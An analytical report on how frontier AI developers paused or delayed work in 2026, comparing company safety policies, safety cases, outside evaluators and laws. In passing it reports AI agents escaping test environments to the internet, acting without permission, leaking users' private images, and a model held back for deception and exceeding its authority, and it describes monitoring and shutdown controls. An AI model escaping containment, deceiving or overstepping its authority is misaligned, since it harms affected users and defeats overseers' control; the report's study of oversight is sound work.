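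| From August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Not disclosed | Too little evidence of alignment |
| September | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | Up to 11 days | An agent's escape to the internet |
| October | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Replaced in November | Deception and exceeding its authority |
| November to January | Anthropic's next pretraining run | At least six weeks | Security and alignment below a new standard |

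### What six weeks costs

One way to measure the cost of a delay is to ask how much progress the developer would normally make in that time. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one scale. The best score on it has been rising by about 14 points a year, so six weeks of progress is worth

14 × 6/52 ≈ 1.6 points

On 9 November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 points, five more than the previous best, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Scores usually rise five points in about four months, so a six-week delay would use up about a third of that lead. But by 17 November Epoch AI had found that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Anthropic's model. A six-week delay could then put Anthropic's next model 1.6 points behind a rival that had kept to its schedule.

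OpenAI hadn't kept to its schedule either. Its two-week and 11-day pauses add up to about one point on the same scale, which would leave a difference of roughly 0.6 points between the companies. The estimate is rough because OpenAI paused only part of its work and kept its largest reinforcement learning run on hold for longer.

The 1.6-point figure is based on Anthropic making no progress for six weeks. Its other research continues, so the figure is probably too high as a measure of lasting damage. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a run that starts six weeks later could get about 23% more out of the same chips. The next model will arrive late, but it should be somewhat better than it would have been without the delay.

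Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario in Gan's race model, used the group's model to estimate how far the delay would push back dangerous capabilities. His median estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) was only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. By the same model, the 14-day waiting period would cause a longer delay if Anthropic kept it in place while AI was speeding up AI research, because it would apply to each successive AI system. In that case, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. All these figures depend heavily on the assumptions of one group's model.

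A delay that hardly slows capabilities can still be worthwhile. If Anthropic's security staff need six more weeks to protect the weights, delaying training by six weeks gives them that time before there are any new weights to steal. The benefit depends on what they finish in that time, which Anthropic hasn't yet had the chance to show.

### Why the schedule moved this time

Accidents seem to have mattered most. Three of the delays in the table came after agents did something they had no permission to do, and outsiders could see some of the consequences, with Hugging Face named as a victim. OpenAI later admitted to dozens more incidents. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in some, its agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images. Unlike skipped tests, these failures had victims, and journalists and one or two governments asked about them.

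OpenAI slowed Astra and made its decision on GPT-6.1 because of test results. In both cases, it had tested for a particular danger, found signs of it and acted before releasing the model. For Astra, OpenAI's policy already stated what it had to do.

Staff pressure probably contributed. The software executive Dan Shipper said in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that researchers inside the AI companies were worried because the problem was older and more widespread than they had first thought. By September, employees had resigned from OpenAI and former researchers' warnings had spread widely online. Sam Altman then told an all-hands meeting that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, Siddiqui reported. At Anthropic, some senior leaders and many employees had signed a public letter asking for more coordination.

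Developers also compete for these employees, so caution can help them recruit. Amodei wrote that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. After a few have done so, he said, other companies become much more interested in the practice. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but points out that a recruit who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise its practices even if they didn't affect the recruit's decision. Rivals could then be misled about what researchers want.

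Political attention gave the companies another reason to be seen slowing down. In September Altman said that emphasizing safety more would have a downside but was worthwhile to maintain confidence in how US companies develop AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). He addressed the United Nations Security Council the same week that OpenAI disclosed its second pause. By the time Amodei published his essay, calls for new restrictions were growing in Washington and a new Congress was about to take office. One reader of StanislavKrym's post found it suspicious that Anthropic's six weeks would end at about the same time.

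A company with a lead over its rivals can delay with less risk of being overtaken. Another commenter on the post, RogerDearnaley, gave an example with invented odds. Suppose a company believes that advanced AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if the company builds it first, and a 60% chance if a rival does. The company can then justify delays short enough to keep its lead. By its own estimates, a longer delay would raise the risk by letting a less careful rival get ahead. But any company that trusts itself more than its rivals can make this argument, even though they can't all be the most careful.

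Rivals were also slowing down at the time. OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic disclosed its own two weeks later, and both stopped or postponed more work in the autumn. In the online race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players tended to copy their opponents' unsafe choices, and companies may similarly copy each other's caution. But each company had also had its own incidents. All these pressures occurred within about five months, so nobody can say which would have been enough alone.

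### Doubts about the pauses

Some critics suspect that developers announce delays for publicity. The headline of Siddiqui's report on Altman's meeting used the phrase "pinkie promises", and Lotz noted that Amodei's essay came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. A reputation for care may help sell AI to businesses and governments, but news that the next model will be late seems unlikely to impress new shareholders. We can't determine the motive from the announcements, and a delay can improve security whatever the motive.

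The timing of OpenAI's pauses doesn't fit well with its chip shortage in September as an explanation. OpenAI first paused reinforcement learning in late July, more than a month before Astra went on sale, and the September pause followed a specific escape. The shortage may have made the second pause easier to accept, since a company that pauses training may be able to use some of the idle chips to serve customers, but it doesn't explain why that pause began.

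A stronger criticism is that the pauses were short and the companies chose the terms. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions to slow down. He also thought the companies still lacked serious controls to prevent incidents. He said this in early September, about three weeks before OpenAI's agent escaped.

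Jackson credited OpenAI for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra but found it worrying that a private company could make that decision alone. A company with that power could also choose to release a model that had tested badly. Mowshowitz has a similar reservation about Anthropic, which he thinks sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice. Lifland has a more basic objection. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so delays of a few weeks would fall far short.

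The companies say the delays hurt them. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's 30 November post, *People must remain in control of the future*, again said the pause had hurt its competitive position. The post added that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to others, which is why both companies now ask for rules that would bind everyone. Neither has published an estimate of the money or time it lost.

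Amodei rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

In early December, Anthropic's pretraining delay still had weeks left, so Amodei's account of it was partly a promise. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. If that access covers its training plans, the evaluators could check when pretraining starts and whether the company has met the higher standard it set for itself.

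## Company commitments that make safety a condition of proceeding

OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026 because it had a policy of slowing down when a model crossed a set threshold. It wrote that policy long before it knew which model would do so. Most frontier developers have published a similar policy, which lets them decide before they fall behind schedule that they won't cut safety work.

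The main tool is the if-then commitment, a promise that if a model reaches a stated level of ability, the developer will have stated safeguards in place before work continues.

### How an if-then commitment works

A complete commitment has five parts:

1. The developer sets a capability threshold, such as a model that can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a biological weapon.
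2. It tests its models against the threshold at stated times.
3. It lists the safeguards that a model above the threshold needs, such as filters and protection against theft of the weights.
4. It names the people who decide whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.
5. If the safeguards aren't ready, it stops training or holds back the release until they are.

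METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three early company policies. Each included conditions for halting development and some plan for oversight, and each let the company change the policy later.

Suppose the developer in the twelve-week example makes such a promise. In week 11 its tests show that the model has crossed the threshold, and the filters will take six weeks to build. Without the promise, it could launch in week 12 and add the filters afterwards. Now it can either delay the launch to week 17, which makes the date the residual, or keep the date and sell the model only to vetted customers, which makes capability scope the residual.

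The promise costs less if the developer tests early. If it finds the problem in week t and needs g weeks to build the safeguards, the launch slips by

t + g − 12 weeks

or not at all if the result is zero or less. Had the developer tested a snapshot in week 5, it would have finished the filters in week 11 and launched on time. A good if-then commitment therefore gives staff a reason to start safety work before anyone needs it.

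There is some evidence that such commitments lead to safety work. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its policy had pushed it to develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons, which it switched on in May 2025 as part of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). This is the company's own account, but the filters exist and their costs are public.

### How the promise can fail

The threshold may be too vague. Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway. A company in more of a hurry could decide from the same evidence that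 the safeguards weren't needed. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned a similarly ambiguous threshold.

The tests may also come too late or too rarely. In October 2024 Anthropic doubled the longest gap it allows between full assessments, from three months' worth of post-training improvements to six. It said the shorter gap had led teams to focus on testing often instead of testing well. That may be true, but a model can improve a lot in six months.

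Exceptions also weaken these commitments. Since 2024 Anthropic has required intensive adversarial testing of its ASL-3 safeguards before general release, but only access controls and monitoring for internal use, safety testing and trusted users. These lighter requirements are sensible when the main danger is misuse by untrusted users, but less reassuring when the model itself is the danger. In the summer of 2026, both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models caused trouble during tests before release.

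Finally, the developer can change the promise. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the weights. It first put the standard into effect that same month. Anthropic argued that the main biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, when the standard was not about to take effect.

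### Anthropic's promise to pause

The biggest revision came in February 2026, when Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, this meant that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

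Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, split the company's safety promise into plans that Anthropic intends to follow whatever its rivals do and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

The two columns differ most for models that could automate AI research, where the industry recommendations describe a result to achieve and Anthropic's own plan lists actions to take. The recommendations call for a strong argument that neither the best-funded states nor any insider, including the company's own chief executive, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic plans to fund ambitious security projects, keep central logs of all critical development work, assess its models' alignment and publish what it finds.

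Anthropic gave several reasons for the change:

- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments that a danger had arrived.
- Governments had moved slowly and were more interested in competitiveness than in safety.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. The research institute RAND has described a level of security meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, and judged it "currently not possible".

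Anthropic could have formally kept the old promise by defining its higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily meet them, but it said this would have undermined the policy's purpose. It also argued that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

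The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accused Anthropic of breaking promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. An Anthropic employee had anticipated this complaint in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. The employee conceded that people could easily have got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

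Anthropic followed its own rules for changing the policy, and it changed its promise openly, before the promise had required a long pause. But a promise to pause matters most when rivals don't pause, and Anthropic decided it couldn't keep the promise in that case. Anyone who joined or supported the company because of the 2023 wording got less than they had expected.

### What Anthropic promises about competitors

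Anthropic kept three of its conditional promises to delay and moved them to an appendix about competitors. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps their wording.

| Situation | What must be true | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed", but only while it believes it has "a significant lead" |
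| Competitors are careful | "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk | To "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement, and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | "a significant effort" to match it, but "we will not necessarily delay" |

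None of these promises requires a delay when the race is close and one serious competitor is careless. In the formal models, the pressure to cut corners is greatest in that situation, and developers a few months apart could easily be in it. Anthropic promises to be careful when it is well ahead, and so has little to lose from caution, or when everyone else is careful too. This makes some sense as a way to encourage cooperation, since it rewards careful rivals, but it also means that a single careless company can release Anthropic from its promise to match the others.

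In April, Anthropic added that it would remain free to pause in situations the appendix doesn't cover, and that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. It postponed pretraining in November because of its own concerns about security and alignment.

The promises to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models. In February Anthropic defined these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July it had changed the definition so that a model counts if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI is advancing at twice the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI and automation is plausibly a major cause. Because the gains multiply, if models would normally become nine times better in a year by Anthropic's measure of compute and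 efficiency, twice the rate would make them about 81 times better.

Anthropic clarified that progress at a constant or slowing rate would not meet the second definition, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The company wants to identify the point at which AI starts to accelerate its own development. As a result, AI could do most of the research without triggering either promise to delay, as long as people still did some work that AI couldn't do and a shortage of chips held progress back.

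### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They can argue that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the directors, must also approve the risk report.

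The extra check is useful because this argument can justify almost any risk. Suppose five companies each add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. Each can argue that stopping alone would only reduce the total from 5% to 4%, so all five continue. Anthropic says it will also report when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, so readers should at least see the larger number.

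Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, as well as a roadmap of safety goals. The goals aren't binding, but the company grades its own progress and says it will try not to lower them just because it can't meet them. Without a rule like this, safety goals with no fixed date would tend to get only the time and compute left over from other work.

Outsiders can read the public reports, but Anthropic must have one reviewed externally only if it covers highly capable models and leaves out important information. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review, and reviewers need its approval. Reviewers get an almost complete copy within a week of the board and the Trust receiving theirs, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The two executives will normally have approved the report by then, so a critical reviewer can embarrass the company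 but can't stop it from proceeding.

Anthropic gives the full report to at least 200 employees, and employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously. An outside firm checks about once a year whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, updated in April 2025, sets two thresholds. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk before deploying it. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also do so during development, even if it plans no release. The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The leaders who have the final say on safeguards are therefore also responsible for the launch, as they were for GPT-4o.

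OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Those conditions help, but the last one ties OpenAI's minimum to the behaviour of the least careful company. If OpenAI requires safeguards rated 8 on an invented scale from 0 to 10 and a rival releases a model with safeguards rated 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective. The condition that the change must not meaningfully increase overall risk might rule this out, but OpenAI would judge whether that condition is met. Under Anthropic's appendix, by contrast, careful competitors increase Anthropic's obligations.

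The Critical threshold had its first real use on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached it in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had been adding safeguards since its first warning in August, and it released Astra two days after confirming the result.

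By then OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as an admission that the rulebook was outdated. The original rules focused mainly on what customers might do with a finished model, while the July breach came from a test inside the company. A developer that rewrites its rules after an accident may be learning from it, but it may also be tempted to write rules that its next model can already pass, so the timing of a rewrite matters.

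Google DeepMind also has thresholds, called critical capability levels, with alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches them. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, reports that when a model sets off an alert, internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve the response. Google DeepMind also warned in its 2025 framework that its use of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, so all three companies have made some of their precautions conditional on what their rivals do.

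### Safety cases for training runs

A simple if-then commitment lets a developer continue work unless a test finds danger, while a commitment that requires a safety case makes the developer stop unless it can show that continuing is safe. The difference matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it was in Anthropic's biology tests.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries, where companies use them to argue that a system is safe enough to deploy. In September OpenAI extended the idea from deploying models to training them. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI ability brings complications that make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

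*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the financial journalist 卜, describes how OpenAI reviews a planned reinforcement learning run. The team planning the run writes a case explaining how it will contain and monitor the model and train it to behave well. Someone from another team then writes a dissent report, challenging the argument and separately estimating the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to the head of safety, the chief scientist, and either the head of research or a vice-president, any of whom can veto the run.

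Letting any one of three reviewers veto a launch is a stronger safeguard than a majority vote. If each reviewer independently has a 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one will spot it 87.5% of the time, but a majority will spot it only 50% of the time. In practice the reviewers aren't independent, since they work for the same company, read the same documents and know the same launch date.

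Some of OpenAI's safety pauses don't depend on an employee having the courage to call for one. If staff fail to acknowledge a priority safety alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone finds a flaw that could undermine the safety case, OpenAI is supposed to begin pausing every run that depends on it. Performance reviews also hold the senior person in charge of a run accountable for its safety case. OpenAI was still implementing these measures when it published them.

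In November OpenAI described further checks. It reviews a model before moving it from research to use by its own staff, and again before releasing it to the public. Reviewing the model at each stage makes it less likely that all the safety work will be left to the last weeks before launch. Training runs have no live internet connection, and according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, though that doesn't include the time taken to decide to give the order.

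In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that developers shouldn't rely on safety cases to set their pace. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than the driver thinks. He also doubts that anyone yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Reviewers would then have to rely on judgment while under pressure to approve, and they could officially approve a weak argument. Companies might also avoid tests that could make a model look bad.

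Part of this criticism applies less to OpenAI's version, because Westover mainly attacks rules that block dangerous deployments, while OpenAI's reviews start during training. But a safety case for one run does little to stop spies from stealing the research behind it, and his doubt about the quality of the arguments in safety cases applies at every stage. The safety case that failed when an agent escaped in September is an example.

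Westover prefers limits that don't depend on proving a particular model safe or dangerous. For example, he suggests barring developers from using any AI model less than six months old for AI research.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic plans to try a much smaller version of that idea, a 14-day wait that gives staff time to look for problems before a new model starts helping to build its successor.

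A fixed wait pushes back the date without requiring agreement on how dangerous the model is. It is also fairly easy to check, because access logs would record when researchers began using the model. People could still argue about which models advance the frontier, or whether a piece of research improves capabilities.

How much a 14-day wait slows a developer depends on how quickly one model leads to the next. If a developer needs 90 days to get from one model to the next and can't start until it can use the newest one, the wait stretches the cycle to 104 days and slows progress by about 13%. If AI speeds up research until the cycle takes only 30 days, the same wait stretches it to 44 days and slows progress by about 32%. These are upper limits, because researchers can keep working with the older model in the meantime. The wait would still slow a company most when its AI was improving fastest,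 which is also when the company would gain most by dropping the experiment.

### Embedded evaluators

Most of these promises depend on facts that only insiders can see, such as when training started or whether somebody ignored an alert. Anthropic's new outside evaluators have roughly the same access as an employee, so they could see whether the company shortened a test or changed a plan, which an evaluator who gets a finished model for a week could not.

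OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. They work on site in a secure environment and examine OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The arrangement has rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest, talking to employees and publishing results.

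These groups can check more than any earlier outsider could, but neither company describes them as having the power to stop a training run. They also depend on the company for access, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Unless they can publish critical reports without the company's approval, they are closer to consultants than to a real check.

Outside assessors also need employees who will talk to them, and OpenAI made that harder in October when it dismissed three safety researchers. One had been METR's technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and another had helped lead the safety case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the company's oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had left colleagues afraid to speak and unsure what they could share with outside experts. OpenAI defended the decision, alleging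 a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Outsiders can't settle who was right about the conduct, but either way, employees who saw three colleagues lose their jobs might well say less to an assessor.

Companies can also ignore employees' warnings. Two OpenAI employees warned top executives about weak security months before the company's agents escaped, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation republished by The Straits Times. Executives told them that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. OpenAI had a safety policy, a board committee and staff who saw the problem, but by this account it still put the release schedule first. The company says it is committed to safety and acts promptly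 on reported problems.

### Whether companies keep their promises

The best systematic evidence concerns an older set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023, which included testing their models and protecting the weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies against a detailed rubric, using only what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

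A zero means that a company published nothing that earned a point, though it may have good security that it prefers not to describe. A high score can overstate a company's safety, because the company can earn it by writing well about its safety work. In a progress report on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) listed access controls, tests by hired hackers and rewards for people who find flaws. This disclosure is useful, but OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments the following year.

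The rubric also couldn't test what a company does when a promise becomes hard to keep, because most of the White House commitments were easy to keep. Among harder promises, OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly never got close to its promised 20% of compute, and Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to pause. By contrast, OpenAI slowed Astra as its framework required and held back GPT-6.1 Astra over behaviour it had promised to treat as a reason to stop a launch. Four cases are too few to show how often companies keep such promises, but the promises that were kept had specific tests attached, and those tests were run.

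The table compares the designs on three points: who can stop work, who can check, and what a broken promise costs.

| Design | Who can stop work | Who can check | Cost of breaking the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes the board and Trust | Staff, annual procedural review, outside reviewers in some cases | Reputation, anger among staff |
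| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Company leaders | Advisory group and board committee | Reputation |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Internal councils | Mostly the same councils | Reputation |
| OpenAI's safety cases for training | Any of three senior reviewers, or an unanswered alert | Another team, internal oversight bodies, auditors | A poor performance review for the run's leader |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic's management | Anyone who can see the access logs | Reputation |
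| Embedded evaluators | They can't stop it | The evaluators themselves | A critical report, if they can publish it |

OpenAI's safety cases look strongest on paper, because several people have a veto, some stops are automatic, and a named person is accountable for the result. They are also the newest, and no outsider has yet reported on whether a reviewer has used the veto. Under its policy, Anthropic discloses more to the public and its own staff, but in most cases two executives decide whether to proceed.

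The last column is weak in almost every row. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February, critics objected loudly, yet its revenue more than tripled in the first few months of the year. Customers were buying a coding agent, and probably few had read the policy. Employees may care more, and a company that competes for researchers can't ignore them entirely, but they can seldom prove what would have happened under the old rules.

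The penalty can be larger where a law requires a company to follow its published framework, as California's now does. Such laws also give companies a reason to publish less demanding promises, or to keep them in a separate document. OpenAI (2026) now has a Frontier Governance Framework for its legal obligations alongside the Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also handles some legal requirements in a separate compliance framework.

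## Rules and agreements that bind all competitors

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made some of their precautions depend on what their rivals do. A law or enforceable agreement covering every competitor would make such conditions less necessary, because a careful company would no longer risk losing customers to less careful rivals.

### How a common rule changes the payoffs

Suppose two companies, A and B, are about to launch similar models. Each can test its model fully or cut the tests to save time. The table gives A's expected profit and then B's, in millions of dollars, after subtracting what each expects to pay for accidents.

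| | B tests fully | B cuts tests |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 50, 50 | 20, 70 |
| A cuts tests | 70, 20 | 40, 40 |

A earns 50 if both A and B test fully, but only 20 if B cuts its tests and A doesn't. Whatever B does, A earns 20 more by cutting its own tests, and the same is true for B. Both therefore cut their tests and earn 40 each.

Suppose a law fines companies $60 million for cutting tests, and inspectors catch half of those that do. The expected profit from cutting tests falls by $30 million.

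| | B tests fully | B cuts tests |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 50, 50 | 20, 40 |
| A cuts tests | 40, 20 | 10, 10 |

Each company now earns 10 more by testing fully, whatever the other does. Both therefore test fully, earn 50 each and pay no fine. A careful company whose rival cheats still earns only 20, so the law protects it only by making cheating unlikely.

To work, the law needs a shared measure of what counts as full testing, since a company could otherwise spend three weeks on easy tests. Somebody has to verify that the companies ran the tests, and a breach has to cost more than it gains. If inspectors catch a share d of breaches and the fine is F million dollars, full testing pays when

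d × F > 20

To deter a breach that would earn a developer an extra $20 million, a fine has to exceed $40 million if inspectors catch half of all breaches, and $400 million if they catch one in 20. An order that stops the launch can work without a fine because it takes away the extra profit, but only if the regulator learns of the breach in time.

The law also has to cover every serious competitor. A third company outside it could take customers from both A and B.

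### What current rules require before a release

Six instruments now apply to frontier developers, or soon will. Three are laws and three are voluntary.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Who can stop a release | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties began in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure the models, report incidents | European Commission, by demanding restriction, withdrawal or recall | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
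| EU code of practice | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | Report to the EU's AI Office and judge the risks acceptable before release | The company | None of its own |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report by release day, report incidents | Nobody | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | Nobody | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
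| Seoul commitments | Voluntary, from May 2024 | Set risk limits and publish a safety framework | The company | None |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight | The company | None |

Only the EU AI Act gives an outside body power over a release, and even it doesn't require companies to get permission to launch. The Commission has to find a problem before it can act, which might not happen until the model is on sale. Its fines are large enough to matter. A fine of 3% of revenue would be $900 million for a company with revenue of $30 billion a year, which Anthropic had reached by April on an annualised basis. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it has much less influence over a model that a developer uses only for its own research.

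Companies can follow the code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, so it has to show compliance another way.

A company that launches a model when its own framework requires a delay breaks California's law, but the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. In the first payoff table, even if that fine were certain, it would only reduce the profit of a company that alone skimped on tests from $70 million to $69 million. That may be enough to make a company publish a report, which is fairly cheap, but probably not enough to make it delay a launch. Bad publicity would also be a deterrent.

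New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill, which barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped that ban. It requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

Both state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a developer that trained a very capable model with less compute might have no legal duty to publish a report on it. The EU's main threshold is ten times lower, and the Commission can also designate models below it.

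In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below set limits. The promise is strong, but each company chooses its own limits and nobody can enforce them.

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord with President Trump on 29 September (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord calls for controls during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that hears from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

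The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could eventually give them a shared measure. But the Accord has no penalty for breaking it, and a company could follow all of it without delaying anything. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

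### Amodei's five principles and Anthropic's leaked bill

Transparency laws and export controls on chips "are not enough", Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) in June, although at the time they had seemed to be all that was possible. On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law:

1. Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
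2. Government agencies or licensed outside groups would test models. The government could block a release, or internal training or use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees.
4. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of future ones.
5. Models that passed set capability thresholds could not go ahead without matching improvements in safety and security.

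These rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay.

On 16 October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

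That court test would be hard to pass before a launch. Anthropic was still unsure how dangerous its models were after running its own biology tests, and a government with the same results would struggle to prove that a catastrophe was imminent. Amodei's fifth principle puts more of the burden on the company, which would have to improve its safeguards before a more capable model could go ahead.

The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He added that following the law shouldn't protect companies from being sued for negligence. Mowshowitz agrees on both points and argues that liability alone isn't enough because the incentives are misaligned.

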